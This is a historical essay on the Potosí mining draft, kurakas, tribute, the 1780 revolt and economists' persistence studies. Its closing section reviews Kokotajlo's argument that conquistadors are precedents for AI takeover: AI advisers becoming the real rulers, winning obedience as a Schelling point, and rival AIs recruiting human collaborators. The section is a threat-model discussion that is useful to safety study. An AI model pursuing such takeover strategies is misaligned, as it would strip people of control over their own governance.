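Toledo's quota of about 14,000 men a year put roughly 4,500 to work in any one week. Between 1578 and 1610 Andean lords won cuts in tribute as their populations shrank, but the viceroys barely changed the quota for Potosí. The weekly figures below come from *Reclutamiento oficial semanal para la mita ordinaria en Potosí (1578-1692)*, a table published by Peru's central bank (BCRP). Its title describes them all as official recruitment, but the figures from 1651 to 1679 look like reports of how many men the kurakas actually delivered.

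| Year | Workers per week | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1578 | 4,426 | Quota |
| 1633 | 4,115 | Quota |
| 1651 | 2,800 | Delivered |
| 1662 | 2,000 | Delivered |
| 1679 | 1,674 | Delivered |
| 1685 | 2,829 | Quota |
| 1692 | 1,367 | Quota |

Even the delivered figures overstate the number of men, because about half of the "workers" counted were payments in silver. In the 1660s perhaps 1,000 drafted men a week came in person, a quarter of the 1633 quota. Barragán Romano's *Dynamics of Continuity and Change* (2016) puts the yearly total at no more than 4,000 by the end of the century and about 3,000 in the eighteenth.

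Cole (1981), in *The Potosi Mita under Hapsburg administration*, traces the payments to fines. Early in the seventeenth century the corregidor of Potosí began fining a kuraka for each man he failed to bring, so that the mine owner could hire a substitute. The fine was at first nine pesos a week and later seven and a half. At the lower rate, a kuraka who owed twenty men and could find only ten paid 75 pesos a week, or 3,900 a year. When an owner kept the money instead of hiring a substitute, people called the missing worker an *indio de faltriquera*, a "pocket Indian".

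In 1659 the viceroy sent a bishop-elect, Francisco de la Cruz, to sort out the labor draft. Cruz reckoned that mine owners were collecting 587,000 pesos a year from the kurakas, while the king's fifth of the silver had fallen to 300,000. At seven pesos a week for each absent man, the rate by then, his total implies about 1,600 absent men, more than most other officials reported. Even 1,000 absent men would have brought in 364,000 pesos, more than the king received. Some owners were evidently making more from missing workers than they could have from mining.

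Cruz banned the payments and forbade anyone to beat the kurakas over them. He went to bed in good health on the night of 23 April 1660 and died in his sleep; Cole writes that the mine owners had poisoned his chocolate.

### Who gained from flight

Toledo had tied the labor duty to a man's home community. A man who moved elsewhere became a *forastero*, or outsider, and like the yanaconas he did not have to serve a turn at Potosí. Fourteen highland districts, including several cities, were exempt, so a family could sometimes escape the draft by moving a few days' walk away.

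Employers welcomed them. In 1608 the kuraka of Puna, near Potosí, went to court to recover four men from a landowner named Pedro Andrada Sotomayor. Andrada produced evidence that they had lived on his farm for thirty years, and two viceroys had already ruled that nobody could send a man home against his will after ten years. The verdict is unknown, but the rule gave every landowner a reason to hide a new arrival until the ten years had passed. Gil Montero and Zagalsky describe how estate owners also paid workers' tribute for them and then used the debt to keep them, so some of the men who had escaped the draft found it hard to leave their new masters.

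Parents and officials hid people too. A viceroy who looked into a surplus of newborn girls in the drafted provinces discovered that families were baptizing their sons as daughters. Corregidores and priests understated the number of men in their districts because they wanted their labor for their own businesses.

Gil Montero and Zagalsky argue that the authorities let migration continue because it supplied workers to mines and estates that received no drafted men. Cole adds a less deliberate reason. The Council of the Indies in Spain had been asking for a new census since the 1650s, but one viceroy after another left the job to his successor. The viceroys could not afford independent census takers and did not trust the local officials who would otherwise do the counting. A low count would also have forced them to cut the quota, and a high one would have angered everyone sheltering migrants.

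### The kuraka between Potosí and his people

The kuraka was personally liable for what his people did not deliver. Cruz reported that mine owners hung kurakas by their hair and whipped them, and that some kurakas had sold their property and even sold their wives and children into servitude. Domingo Yelma, the lord of Calcha, complained that mine owners had whipped him and jailed his wife and children because he could not pay.

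Gabriel Fernández Guarache's experience shows how much the job could demand. He was a rich kuraka of Pacajes, south of Lake Titicaca, and served as the province's draft captain ten times between 1628 and 1660, often after another man ran away from the post. He spent most of 1633 rounding up absent men and holding them in the La Paz jail, at his own expense, until the corregidor there let them all go. He later told the government that he had been able to deliver only 176 men in person and had paid for 1,000 others in silver.

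Not even a rich man could pay such sums from his own pocket. Some workers from Pacajes hired themselves out to nearer mines for 150 pesos, which covered their obligation. Elsewhere kurakas collected from women and old men, who owed nothing by law, and rented community fields to outsiders or sold them to Spaniards. This met the quota for another year but used up the land that gave people a reason to obey a kuraka and stay in his community. Some kurakas also enriched themselves. In 1673 the corregidor of Paucarcolla accused one of collecting silver for the draft and keeping it.

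Bartolomé González, a draft captain in Porco, asked the high court in 1679 for permission to carry a sword and dagger. Four men he had tried to send to Potosí in 1668 had once beaten him and another time pelted him with sticks and stones. His witnesses outnumbered the attackers, but none had gone to help him. González had found these men but could not safely approach them, whereas Polo de Ondegardo had earlier praised the lords for finding missing men within hours.

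### The attempt to do without the kurakas

In the 1680s a viceroy, the Duke of Palata, tried the policy Polo had warned against. Cole's *Viceregal Persistence versus Indian Mobility* follows the scheme from start to finish. Palata ordered a census of the whole viceroyalty in 1683, and officials in what is now Bolivia took five years to complete it. They found that the native population there had fallen by nearly half since 1573. Even in the sixteen drafted provinces, about half of those who remained were outsiders or yanaconas.

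Palata then extended the draft to outsiders, yanaconas and several previously exempt districts. Each man would owe only his own labor and tribute, not that of the dead or absent. On paper this was fairer than Toledo's system, and the tribute per head was lower.

Palata did not realize that outsiders were already paying, through the rents and collections that kurakas used to fill their quotas. The new rules banned those methods and required kurakas to collect fixed amounts from named individuals, many of whom had died or left during the long count. When the orders arrived in 1689, outsiders fled again, this time into lowlands beyond Spanish control. Kurakas resigned, ran away or went to jail. Some corregidores seized men themselves and marched them to Potosí as prisoners. At least twice, the prisoners killed or wounded their guards and escaped.

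The next viceroy, the Count of Monclova, reversed most of this in 1692. He released the outsiders and yanaconas and cut the weekly draft to 1,367, close to the number the communities were actually sending. The draft began to work again. His predecessor's reform had failed partly because of epidemics and haste, so it was not a clean test of direct rule. But it failed in the way Polo had predicted in 1571, since the officials had a list of names and no way to find the people on it.

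### Why the Crown kept a draft that barely worked

A viceroy had proposed abolishing the mita as early as 1670, partly persuaded by Fernández Guarache's petitions. The Crown refused in 1673, mainly because it feared losing silver revenue. Landowners, priests, kurakas and rival mining towns wanted the men for themselves and kept asking for abolition, while the Potosí mine owners kept asking for 14,000 men. As Barragán Romano shows, neither side was strong enough to win, so the Crown left a reduced draft in place.

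The mine owners valued the mita for its low wages, as their response to a royal order of 1697 showed. The order let them keep their drafted men but required them to pay these men as much as hired ones. The owners fought it for decades, at one point with a lockout, and in 1732 the Crown gave up on equal pay. The encyclopedia article *Mita* goes so far as to say that Potosí's poor ore could not have been mined profitably in the eighteenth century without the cheap labor.

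Barragán Romano points out that the draft also brought to Potosí people who had land at home and no need to come. Some of them worked for hire in their weeks off and also mined for themselves on weekends, as *kajchas*, selling the ore or grinding it in small mills. The mine owners called this theft. In 1762 the small millers supplied 16 percent of the silver that the royal bank bought, and native men and women owned most of the mills. The Crown taxed their silver and often tolerated them.

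### Courts and Inca ancestors

Andean people had been using Spanish law against such demands since the conquest, and the best protection it offered was noble rank. Recognized nobles were exempt from tribute and labor turns. In 1569 Rodrigo Sutiq Callapiña, from the district of Pacariqtambo near Cuzco, tried to prove that he was a noble. He claimed descent from Manco Capac, the first Inca, who according to Inca tradition had come out of a cave in that district. He presented eight witnesses from Cuzco's recognized Inca nobility, whose stated ages ran from 85 to 132.

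The ages are not credible, since a man of 132 would have been born in 1437, but the Spanish authorities accepted the claim. Two of Callapiña's grandsons later used a copy of the file to support their own petitions. Gary Urton, who studied the document, thinks families like this one also changed the origin story, placing it in a real district where they had relatives. The Spaniards had made descent from the Incas worth money, and could check a claim only by asking other people who claimed the same descent.

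Lords also won cases as a group. In 1677 the draft captains sued Joseph Fernández Valencia, the official who supervised them at Potosí. They said he jailed them on arrival, borrowed their mules, and made them supply building materials for his mine and decorations for his parties. The corregidor suspended him briefly. The captains appealed, and higher authorities fined him heavily and removed him permanently, but the quotas did not change.

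People who were not real lords could also use the courts. In 1673 Francisco Sonco Cari came before the high court, claiming to be the chief lord of Asillo, and accused his corregidor of forcing him to buy wine, mules and clothing at inflated prices. The court sent a judge, and the people of Asillo told him that Sonco Cari was a commoner they had once sent to Potosí. Cole suspects that Sonco Cari was taking revenge. The corregidor may instead have pressured the witnesses, since forced sales of this kind were real and spreading.

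### Forced sales and the revolt of 1780

The *reparto* was the forced sale of goods. The Crown had begun selling the post of corregidor in the seventeenth century, and a man who bought one had a few years to recover the price. He did so by making people in his district buy things they did not need, at prices he set. The Crown legalized this in the 1750s. By then, Gil Montero and Zagalsky report, the forced sales and the payments for missing draft workers were the heaviest burdens on native communities. The corregidor commonly used the kuraka to hand out the goods and collect the debts, which gave villagers another reason to distrust their lord.

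Officials were also replacing hereditary kurakas with men who suited them. In 1778 Tomás Katari, a commoner from Macha, traveled more than 2,000 kilometers to Buenos Aires to complain that his people's appointed kuraka was stealing tribute, and he offered to deliver more of it himself. The dispute that followed grew into an uprising north of Potosí in 1780.

José Gabriel Condorcanqui, kuraka of three towns south of Cuzco, had also tried the courts. He owned mule trains that carried goods to Potosí, and he claimed descent from Túpac Amaru, the last Inca of Vilcabamba, whom Toledo had executed in 1572. In 1777 he asked the government in Lima to recognize his descent and to release his people from the Potosí draft, but he went home without either.

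On 4 November 1780 Condorcanqui, now calling himself Túpac Amaru II, seized his corregidor, Antonio de Arriaga. He made Arriaga sign letters calling for money and weapons and summoning people to the town of Tungasuca, then hanged him there six days later. Pizarro had used the captive Atahualpa in much the same way. Túpac Amaru announced that he was acting on the king's orders, and declared an end to the forced sales and the Potosí draft. Tens of thousands joined him, but he failed to take Cuzco in January 1781, and Spanish forces captured him that April. The fighting continued around Lake Titicaca and La Paz for more than a year. By common estimates, about 100,000 people died.

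Many kurakas fought for the king. *Linajes y probanzas de nobleza* finds that the firmest opponents of the revolt were the lineages that had sought royal recognition of their nobility in the eighteenth century. They had paid for genealogies, churches and murals, and their position depended on the king who had confirmed it. Túpac Amaru ordered his men to plunder the houses of one such noble, Diego Choquehuanca of Azángaro. Túpac Amaru had sought the same recognition without success, which may help explain why he rebelled, though many other disappointed litigants never did.

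### The attack on the kurakas

José Antonio de Areche, the inspector whom the king had sent to reform Peru's finances, sentenced Túpac Amaru to death in Cuzco in May 1781. Pensamiento Penal (2016) reprints the Spanish text of the sentence. Areche ordered soldiers to drag Túpac Amaru to the main square, where he had to watch the punishment of his wife, Micaela Bastidas, two of his sons, his uncle and his brother-in-law before his own execution. The sentence's stated aims included restoring "just subordination to God, to the King and to his Ministers".

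Areche also targeted the memory of the Incas. Noble families wore Inca dress at festivals and hung portraits of Inca rulers in their houses. Spanish courts had long accepted these displays as signs of rank, and the Crown had rewarded families for two centuries for proving Inca descent, but its officials now treated such proof as a danger. Iglesias (2016), in *Imágenes controversiales*, examines how Areche and Cuzco's bishop, Juan Manuel Moscoso, justified suppressing these images and symbols.

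The rebels won some of what they wanted. The Crown banned the forced sales and in 1784 replaced the corregidores with intendants and their local deputies. O'Phelan, in *El sur andino a fines del siglo XVIII*, calls these the most notable gains of the revolt but asks how far they held in practice. The deputies often still sold goods to villagers, though they had no legal authority to do so.

Areche wanted to end hereditary succession to the kuraka's office. The Crown was more cautious and spared the loyal families, but it increasingly gave tribute collection to appointees, many of them Spaniards or people of mixed descent. The old office survived in places. *In Spite of Her Sex* (Garrett, 2015) recounts how the leading men of Muñani asked the royal court in Cuzco in 1797 to depose their *cacica*, María Teresa Choquehuanca. They called her incompetent and said a woman should not hold the post,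 but they did not dispute her family's right to rule. Sixteen years after the revolt, a loyal dynasty still had its office, and its subjects still expected a royal court to decide who held it.

The Crown also reformed tribute so that people paid where they lived rather than where their ancestors came from, which ended much of the advantage of moving away. Gil Montero and Zagalsky report that by the late 1780s, tribute was worth more to the Crown than silver in Charcas, for the first time in the colony's history. Palata's idea of taxing outsiders worked a century later, when officials applied it to tribute without also demanding that everyone go to Potosí.

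### Abolition

In 1793 Victorián de Villava, the Crown's attorney at the high court in Charcas, attacked the Potosí draft as "temporary slavery". He argued that the mines served private owners, so the king had no right to force anyone to work in them in the name of the public good. The governor of Potosí replied that the state could not prosper without forced labor. The draft survived this dispute too, but Villava's arguments reappeared in the writings of men who later led independence movements.

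Napoleon's invasion of Spain ended the deadlock. While the French held the king, an assembly with American delegates met at Cádiz and abolished the mita on 21 October 1812. Ferdinand VII annulled the assembly's acts when he returned in 1814, so his enemies had to ban the mita again. An assembly in Buenos Aires had already done so in 1813. José de San Martín banned forced native labor in Peru in August 1821, and Simón Bolívar's victory brought the same policy to the highlands by 1825. In Cuzco that July, Bolívar also abolished the title and authority of the kurakas.

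### The republics keep the tax

San Martín abolished tribute in 1821 because he considered it a mark of shame, and Bolívar abolished it in Bolivia in December 1825. Within a few years, each of the new Andean governments had brought it back, usually as the *contribución de indígenas*, or "natives' contribution".

| | Peru | Bolivia | Ecuador |
|---|---|---|---|
| First abolished after independence | 1821 | 1825 | 1821 |
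| Restored | 1826 | 1826 | 1828 |
| Abolished again | 1854 | 1874, in law | 1857 |
| Approximate share of state revenue in the 1830s | A third | 40 percent or more | A quarter to a third |

The shares are rough, because the accounts are incomplete and governments often counted taxes they had not yet collected, but they are high enough to explain the reversal. The republics had foreign debts and armies to pay, the wars had ruined many mines, and few other taxes brought in much. Like the Spaniards of the 1530s, the new rulers had taken over a country they could not yet administer. This time the lists of taxpayers were in Spanish, so officials could keep using them.

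The new republics kept the tax and the rolls but gave up the labor draft, which by then supplied few workers. The law no longer recognized hereditary lords, so governors and village officers collected the tax. The money now went to Lima, La Paz and Quito instead of to the king. Local officials, priests and landowners still demanded unpaid work, as they had under Spain, although the law no longer allowed it.

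Peru could afford to end the tax before Bolivia could. From the 1840s it earned large sums by exporting guano, the seabird droppings that European farmers used as fertilizer, and Ramón Castilla abolished the tax in July 1854, while he was fighting a civil war and needed native support. Bolivia had no guano boom on that scale. Its law of 1874 aimed to divide community land into private plots and tax the land instead of the person. Many communities in northern Potosí resisted and insisted on paying the old tax into the twentieth century because they regarded the payment as proof that the land was theirs.

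## What economists have measured since 2002

Historians have mostly studied tribute and labor drafts town by town, through lawsuits and inspections. Since 2002 economists have combined records from hundreds of places to see whether native institutions determined where the Spaniards used forced labor, and whether that labor still affects the places that supplied it. Garfias and Sellars' study of epidemics and the encomienda in Mexico is part of this research.

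### Native hierarchy and colonial labor

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued in *Reversal of Fortune* (2002) that Europeans set up different institutions in rich and poor regions. In densely settled places such as Mexico and Peru, Europeans could live on native tribute and forced labor, so they kept or created institutions for extracting both. In thinly settled places such as much of North America, they had few people to exploit, so they settled there in large numbers and wanted laws that protected their own property. Those laws helped these places grow richer once industry made investment more profitable. Former colonies that had more towns and people in 1500 therefore tend to be poorer today.

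Arias and Girod (2012), in *Indigenous Origins of Colonial Institutions*, looked at native rulers to explain how a few hundred Spaniards got so many people to work, which population density doesn't explain. They divided the Americas into 444 territories and recorded how people in each organized labor and tribute fifty years before Europeans arrived. They classed a territory as highly hierarchical if its rulers ran a rotating labor draft and its people also sent regular tribute to an outside power, as in central Mexico. They classed it as low in hierarchy if nobody could regularly call up workers or collect tribute. They then checked which kinds of labor colonists were using fifty years after settling in each territory. One kind was "assigned labor", which includes the encomienda and the later drafts of native workers.

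| Native hierarchy before contact | Share of territories | Later had assigned labor | Later had free labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 33% | 70% |
| Medium | 60% | 59% | 45% |
| High | 28% | 88% | 12% |

Some territories had more than one kind of labor. After adjusting for altitude, latitude, rainfall and distance from a port, Arias and Girod estimate that moving from low to high native hierarchy made assigned labor 37 percentage points more likely and free labor 40 points less likely. The pattern also holds when they adjust for which European country colonized the territory. Colonists mostly brought in enslaved Africans where they found minerals or could grow sugar or tobacco but had no strong native hierarchy to use.

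Arias and Girod explain the pattern with a bargaining model. A colonist can keep a native leader and share the output with him, or replace him and lose some of it. In a society with foremen and regular labor turns, work goes on almost as well under a new leader, so the colonist can keep most of the output by threatening to replace the current one. In a band that follows a respected elder, removing the elder leaves the colonist with nobody who can give orders.

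Mexico after 1550 fits this model well, because viceroys could replace a hereditary lord with an elected commoner and still collect tribute. The Andes fit less well, since the Duke of Palata's officials could not find workers once many kurakas had resigned or run away.

The study also does not clearly separate the effect of hierarchy from that of population density. Societies with labor drafts were usually densely settled, and the main estimates do not adjust for density. Arias and Girod may partly be measuring the effect of density that Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson had described.

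The Crown's conflicting needs, which Abad and Maurer describe, also affected the choice of labor system. The encomienda rewarded conquerors most directly but gave them the most power, while a state-run draft let the Crown decide who got the workers.

Economists disagree about whether a shortage of workers leads to more coercion. Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that it does, because forcing people to work saves an employer more when wages are high. Others argued that scarce workers are harder to coerce because rival employers will take them in. Both happened in the Andes. Toledo set up the Potosí draft after epidemics had made free labor scarce and expensive, and landowners later weakened it by sheltering men who fled it.

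Taking over a native institution did not always keep the population in place. Two kingdoms in Nicaragua already held slaves, and from 1526 Spaniards persuaded the kingdoms' rulers to sell them war captives. Abad and Maurer cite ship manifests that show more than 99,000 people leaving for Panama between 1530 and 1536. The Crown banned direct enslavement in 1530 but still let Spaniards buy slaves from native authorities. A survey around 1548 found only 11,343 tributary households left in Nicaragua.

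### Dell's comparison along the mita boundary

The districts of Peru that sent men to the mines are poor today, but they are also high, cold and remote, and might have been poor anyway. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, tried to separate the effects of the labor draft from those of geography, using a method called regression discontinuity.

Suppose a school gives a scholarship to every student who scores at least 80 on a test. Students who score 79 and 80 are nearly alike, apart from the scholarship. If earnings ten years later rise gradually with test scores but jump at 80, the scholarship probably caused the jump.

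Dell used a line on the map in place of the test score. By her account, communities inside the line sent a seventh of their men to Potosí or to the mercury mines at Huancavelica, and communities outside it sent none. Much of this boundary follows the steep edge of the highlands, where climate and crops change too. Dell therefore studied only the part that crosses the Andes in southern Peru, where the land is about equally high on both sides. She estimated

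outcome = γ × mita + f(location) + boundary segment effect + controls,

where "mita" is 1 inside the line and 0 outside. The function f is a smooth surface that allows living standards to change gradually across the region, and γ measures any sudden step at the line. The segment effects mean that Dell mostly compares districts near the same part of the boundary.

Dell took her consumption data from a 2001 household survey and her height data from a 2005 census of schoolchildren aged 6 to 9. Children counted as stunted if they were far below the international median height for their age. Within 50 kilometers of the boundary, the data covered 1,013 households in 52 districts and 100,446 children in 185 districts. She left out the city of Cuzco, which lies on the boundary but mostly on the exempt side, because its wealth comes partly from its time as the Inca capital.

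Nobody knows the right shape for the smooth surface, so Dell tried three main versions. The first used latitude and longitude together, the second used distance from Potosí, and the third used distance from the boundary.

| Estimated step inside the boundary | Latitude and longitude | Distance to Potosí | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption, 2001 | −28% | −28% | −20% |
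| Stunted children, 2005 | +8.7 points | +7.8 points | +6.4 points |
| Haciendas per district, 1689 | −12.7 | −10.3 | −11.3 |
| Regional roads, meters per square kilometer | −29 | −33 | −36 |
| Farm households selling crops, 1994 | −7 points | −21 points | −23 points |

Dell summarizes the main results as about 25 percent lower consumption and 6 percentage points more child stunting than in exempt districts. In that region, 40 percent of children were stunted. The consumption result is less certain. In the version that uses latitude and longitude, its margin of error runs from about half the consumption of exempt districts to 10 percent more. The stunting estimates use far more data and agree more closely with one another.

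Dell used Toledo's inspection to check whether the two sides already differed before the draft. Near the boundary, his officials had set tribute per man between 2 and 4 percent higher on the drafted side, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the drafted districts were unlikely to have started out more than about 4 percent poorer, at least as the inspectors judged people's ability to pay. That judgment could have missed other advantages, such as being close to Cuzco. Dell got similar results when she left out districts with Inca royal estates, which makes an advantage inherited from the Incas less likely but does not rule it out.

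### Haciendas and roads

To explain how a draft that ended in 1812 could affect children in 2005, Dell starts with haciendas, large rural estates with their own resident workers. Their owners competed with the mines for labor, so by her account colonial officials discouraged haciendas in drafted districts and protected communal land there. In 1689 the average drafted district had one hacienda, and Dell estimates it would have had about eleven more without the draft.

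In exempt districts, hacienda owners held secure titles and had political connections, and in the twentieth century they lobbied for roads. In drafted districts, by Dell's account, Peru abolished communal land tenure in 1821 without giving peasants enforceable titles. Estates expanded onto peasants' land in the late nineteenth century, often by force, and the peasants rebelled repeatedly. Today paved roads reach 40 percent of exempt districts but only 18 percent of drafted ones. Farmers who can't get crops to market are more likely to grow food only for themselves.

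Schooling explains less. Dell found lower literacy in drafted districts in 1876 and fewer years of school in 1940, but little clear difference by 2001.

Dell's explanation suggests that villagers may have been better off near large landowners than without them. She argues that the realistic alternative for Peruvian peasants was a community with little protection from the state, rather than a secure family farm. She calls the link between landowners and roads a hypothesis.

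Migration could also explain part of the gap. Parish reports from 1689 show that 52.5 percent of people in a group of exempt districts had ancestors assigned to live elsewhere, compared with 35 percent in drafted districts. If the healthiest or most skilled people fled, their descendants might still be better off. Dell did not have the data to test this.

### The dispute over the boundary

The most direct challenge comes from *The long shadow of history?* (Abad and Maurer, 2025), which studied 500 native settlements across Peru. It found that forced labor seriously damaged communities, but that the effects had nearly disappeared before the colonial period ended.

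Abad and Maurer explain their disagreement with Dell in *The arm of history is long, but not always strong* (2025). Dell used lists of drafted provinces and counted every modern district in them as drafted. Abad and Maurer object that colonial provinces did not have fixed borders. A province included wherever members of its communities lived, so people from different provinces could live side by side. When they matched individual settlements to modern places, they found drafted and exempt settlements mixed together, with no clear line between them.

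In their data, the population of communities under forced labor fell relative to others for about a century and then recovered. They found no lasting effect on population, landownership, literacy, roads or night-time light, which economists use as a rough measure of economic activity. Using Dell's boundary, they reproduced her education result, but her road result did not hold up with data from another year or source.

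They also criticize Dell's explanation. They know of no historians who say that haciendas made tenants better off. Her sources on banditry and revolt cover only drafted areas, so they cannot show that exempt areas were calmer. Peru's military government broke up the haciendas after 1969. Dell reports that 20 percent of household heads in exempt districts got their land through this reform, compared with 9 percent in drafted ones. Some of the difference she measured could therefore date from the 1970s.

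Abad and Maurer make a strong case against Dell's map, but mapping errors alone do not explain her results. If she had put settlements on the wrong side at random, the two sides would normally have looked more alike, so something else would have to differ between her two groups of districts. Abad and Maurer's list of modern outcomes leaves out her two main results, household consumption and child stunting. By their own account, Dell disputed their historical data when a journal editor asked her to comment on an earlier version of their paper.

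### Neighboring districts and false precision

Part of the difference could be chance. Neighboring districts usually have similar weather, soils, markets and roads, so fifty districts in one region contain less independent information than fifty scattered at random. If a computer generates a random map of hills and valleys and someone draws a line across it, the land on one side will often be higher, even though the line had nothing to do with the hills. A statistical test that treats every point as independent may make such a difference look very unlikely to be chance.

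In *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly (2019) examined this problem in 27 studies of history's long-term effects, including Dell's. Kelly replaced real data with random patterns in which nearby places resembled each other. In most of the studies, a random pattern often explained modern outcomes better than the historical cause did. The historical cause could also appear to explain random outcomes. In *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, Kelly (2021) warns that the results of such studies commonly look much more certain than they are.

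Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, turned these checks into a new procedure. They replaced the historical cause with random spatial patterns to see how often those patterns produced an equally strong result, and ran a similar check with artificial outcomes.

Dell's study has some protection because its smooth surfaces are meant to remove gradual regional differences. But her main margins of error allow for similarities among people in the same district, not among neighboring districts. With her most flexible surface, the consumption result is already uncertain and the stunting result only weakly significant, and larger margins of error would weaken both.

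As of 2026, the 25 percent figure is best treated as an estimated gap between two groups of districts in southern Peru. The labor draft may have caused this gap, but economists no longer agree on where the drafted communities were or whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

### Surnames and population loss

The early damage is better established. Colonial officials often hid native workers from the census, so Carpio and Guerrero (2021), in *Did the Colonial mita Cause a Population Collapse?*, counted modern surnames instead. Andean people did not use surnames before the conquest. Priests assigned them at baptism, and children inherited their father's.

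Suppose a village starts with 100 surnames, each shared by five men. If many men die or leave over several generations, some surnames disappear. The population may later recover, but births add people only to the surviving surnames. The number of surnames can therefore be evidence of a past loss even after the population has recovered.

Using the 2011 voter roll and a boundary very similar to Dell's, Carpio and Guerrero found that drafted districts had about 37 percent fewer surnames than exempt ones, and about 48 percent fewer surnames that occurred in only one district. They argue that the population loss must have been larger than the loss of surnames, since fewer people probably had each surviving surname too.

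That argument works best if the missing people died or moved far away. A man who moved from a drafted village to an exempt one nearby could remove a surname from one side and add it to the other, which would widen the gap without anyone dying. Carpio and Guerrero treat flight as part of the draft's effect, but they cannot tell how much of the loss came from flight rather than death. Surnames also can't show exactly when people disappeared.

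Using different data and a different map, Abad and Maurer also found that forced labor reduced local populations at first. Carpio and Guerrero estimate that drafted districts still have 42 to 47 percent fewer people, a figure that depends on the disputed boundary, while Abad and Maurer find that the difference disappeared before independence.

### Inca roads and Toledo's towns

Other economists have looked for lasting effects of what the Incas built. In *Long-term effects of the Inca Road*, Franco, Galiani and Lavado (2021) compared development in areas of modern Peru near the old road network with development in areas far from it. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, they report that the road raised average schooling by one year and hourly wages by 20 percent, and reduced child stunting by 5 percent.

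These figures are hard to interpret because the Incas chose where to build roads. The University of Puget Sound's *Qhapaq Ñan and Long-Term Economic Development* notes that social, economic and geographical factors determined the route. A valley with good land and many people could have attracted an Inca road in 1480 and a highway in 1950, and would probably have been richer than its neighbors without either. The Spaniards also kept using the main routes, so the estimates combine any effect of the Inca roads with the effects of centuries of later trade.

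Elizalde and Kampanelis (2025), in *Pre-colonial institutions and economic development in Latin America*, compared the homelands of 257 ethnic groups and found that places with more developed institutions before the conquest are more developed today. This finding and that of Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson could both be true, because the latter compared former colonies around the world, including the United States and Canada. Mexico could have fallen behind the United States while its old centers stayed ahead of its other regions. Elizalde and Kampanelis' result does not show whether the institutions themselves lasted or people simply kept living in the best places.

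Artiles (2026), in *Ethnic Diversity, Historical Economic Exchange, and Development*, studied Toledo's resettlement towns, some of which combined different ethnic groups. Economists have often found that such diversity holds back development, but Artiles found better results today where the groups had a history of exchanging crops among themselves. If Artiles is right, the long-term effect of the resettlement depended partly on how people had obtained food before Toledo moved them.

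## AI and existing institutions: the argument from the conquest, 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, used the conquest to argue against a common picture of AI takeover, in which an AI starts in one laboratory with very little money and so would need godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. Cortés and Pizarro also started with very little, and their technology was far from godlike.

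### Takeover as getting people to obey

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) added a third conqueror, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. By 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He had no help from plague or civil war, and some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo did not think weapons could explain all this. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they would have known the country far better than the Spaniards did. He guessed that the Spaniards also had more experience dealing with unfamiliar peoples. The Aztecs and Incas had often conquered others, but mostly neighbors whose customs they knew.

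Because the conquests depended so much on diplomacy, he suggested imagining a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, rather than a war between humans and robots. In this scenario, the side with the advisers wins. By then the advisers have become the real rulers, and they use the humans who obey them to put down the rest.

That June, Kokotajlo generalized the idea in a short talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. Military takeover, he said, is "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror does this partly by beating rivals and partly by being a better Schelling point than they are. A Schelling point is the choice people settle on because they expect everyone else to do the same. A lord who thinks his neighbors are about to join the Spaniards has a reason to join first. Each victory then supplies allies for the next. Asked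 about technology, he added that an AI takeover would realistically be mostly non-military.

The Peruvian case supports much of this argument. Many lords obeyed Pizarro's orders because they came through Manco, but Manco later used the same authority against the Spaniards. An AI adviser would run a similar risk as long as people obeyed the human leader rather than the adviser.

Kokotajlo expected rival AIs to succeed despite their quarrels, as the conquistadors had. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay from around the start of 2024, drew a different lesson from the same rivalry. Cortés attacked early because he did not want another Spaniard to get there first. A group of AIs that feared its competitors might also strike before it was ready, and would then need human collaborators. The essay suggests that the group might even keep its promises to them, since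 the Spaniards gave their allies substantial long-term benefits. Tlaxcala did receive such benefits, but Huejotzinco, a smaller ally with less bargaining power, did not.

### What Kokotajlo read afterwards

Kokotajlo began his first piece by saying he was not a historian and had not looked into the cases in detail. He had relied on Wikipedia and had first heard of Albuquerque that morning. He also wrote that a few historical cases could not prove anything about AI. When readers objected that he had neglected disease, he limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption. He later read three long histories and withdrew that limit.

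One of the books he read was William Prescott's nineteenth-century account of both conquests. He published his expectations beforehand in *Predictions/questions about conquistadors* and scored them afterwards. He was 80 percent confident that, after reading the book, he would give Cortés more than a 10 percent chance of winning without smallpox. He judged the prediction correct, mainly because Cortés had already ruled Mexico for several months, with the emperor Moctezuma as his captive, before the disease arrived. The story of that rule comes largely from Cortés himself, who had good reason to exaggerate his control.

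Kokotajlo was 60 percent confident he would find that disease later helped the Spaniards stay in power, for example by leaving people too weak to rebel. He scored this prediction somewhere between ambiguous and wrong. But Prescott wrote mostly about the fighting, and the relevant evidence comes from later decades. Garfias and Sellars found that in those decades the Crown took more direct control where epidemics had killed more people.

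One reader told Kokotajlo that a book from that period was a poor guide and recommended several modern ones, including Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. The reader also objected to the word "conquered", arguing that the Spaniards had destroyed two new and unpopular empires with local help and that most people came under Spanish control only much later. Kokotajlo admitted that he didn't yet know what had happened after Cortés and Pizarro won, but replied that the delay did not matter for his purposes. He considered a people conquered once they no longer had a realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst consequences took another century to arrive.

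This is a reasonable definition, but it is hard to apply. Manco came close to retaking Cuzco four years after Atahualpa's capture. In the 1540s, fear of revolt still led the Crown to tolerate encomenderos it distrusted. Tens of thousands joined Túpac Amaru in 1780. All of these efforts failed, so one could argue that the window had closed by 1532, but one could also argue that it stayed open for 250 years. People at the time had no way to tell, and people trying to judge how much time they have left with AI may be no better able to.

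### The exchange about imprecise control

The published version of the June talk drew a longer argument about whether conquerors gain from conquest. A commenter named Pongo assumed that a conqueror has to keep soldiers in a new region for about a generation and gains little or nothing from it on balance. Kokotajlo answered that 98 percent of Cortés's army had been native allies, and that Cortés sent native armies against neighboring states as soon as Tenochtitlan fell.

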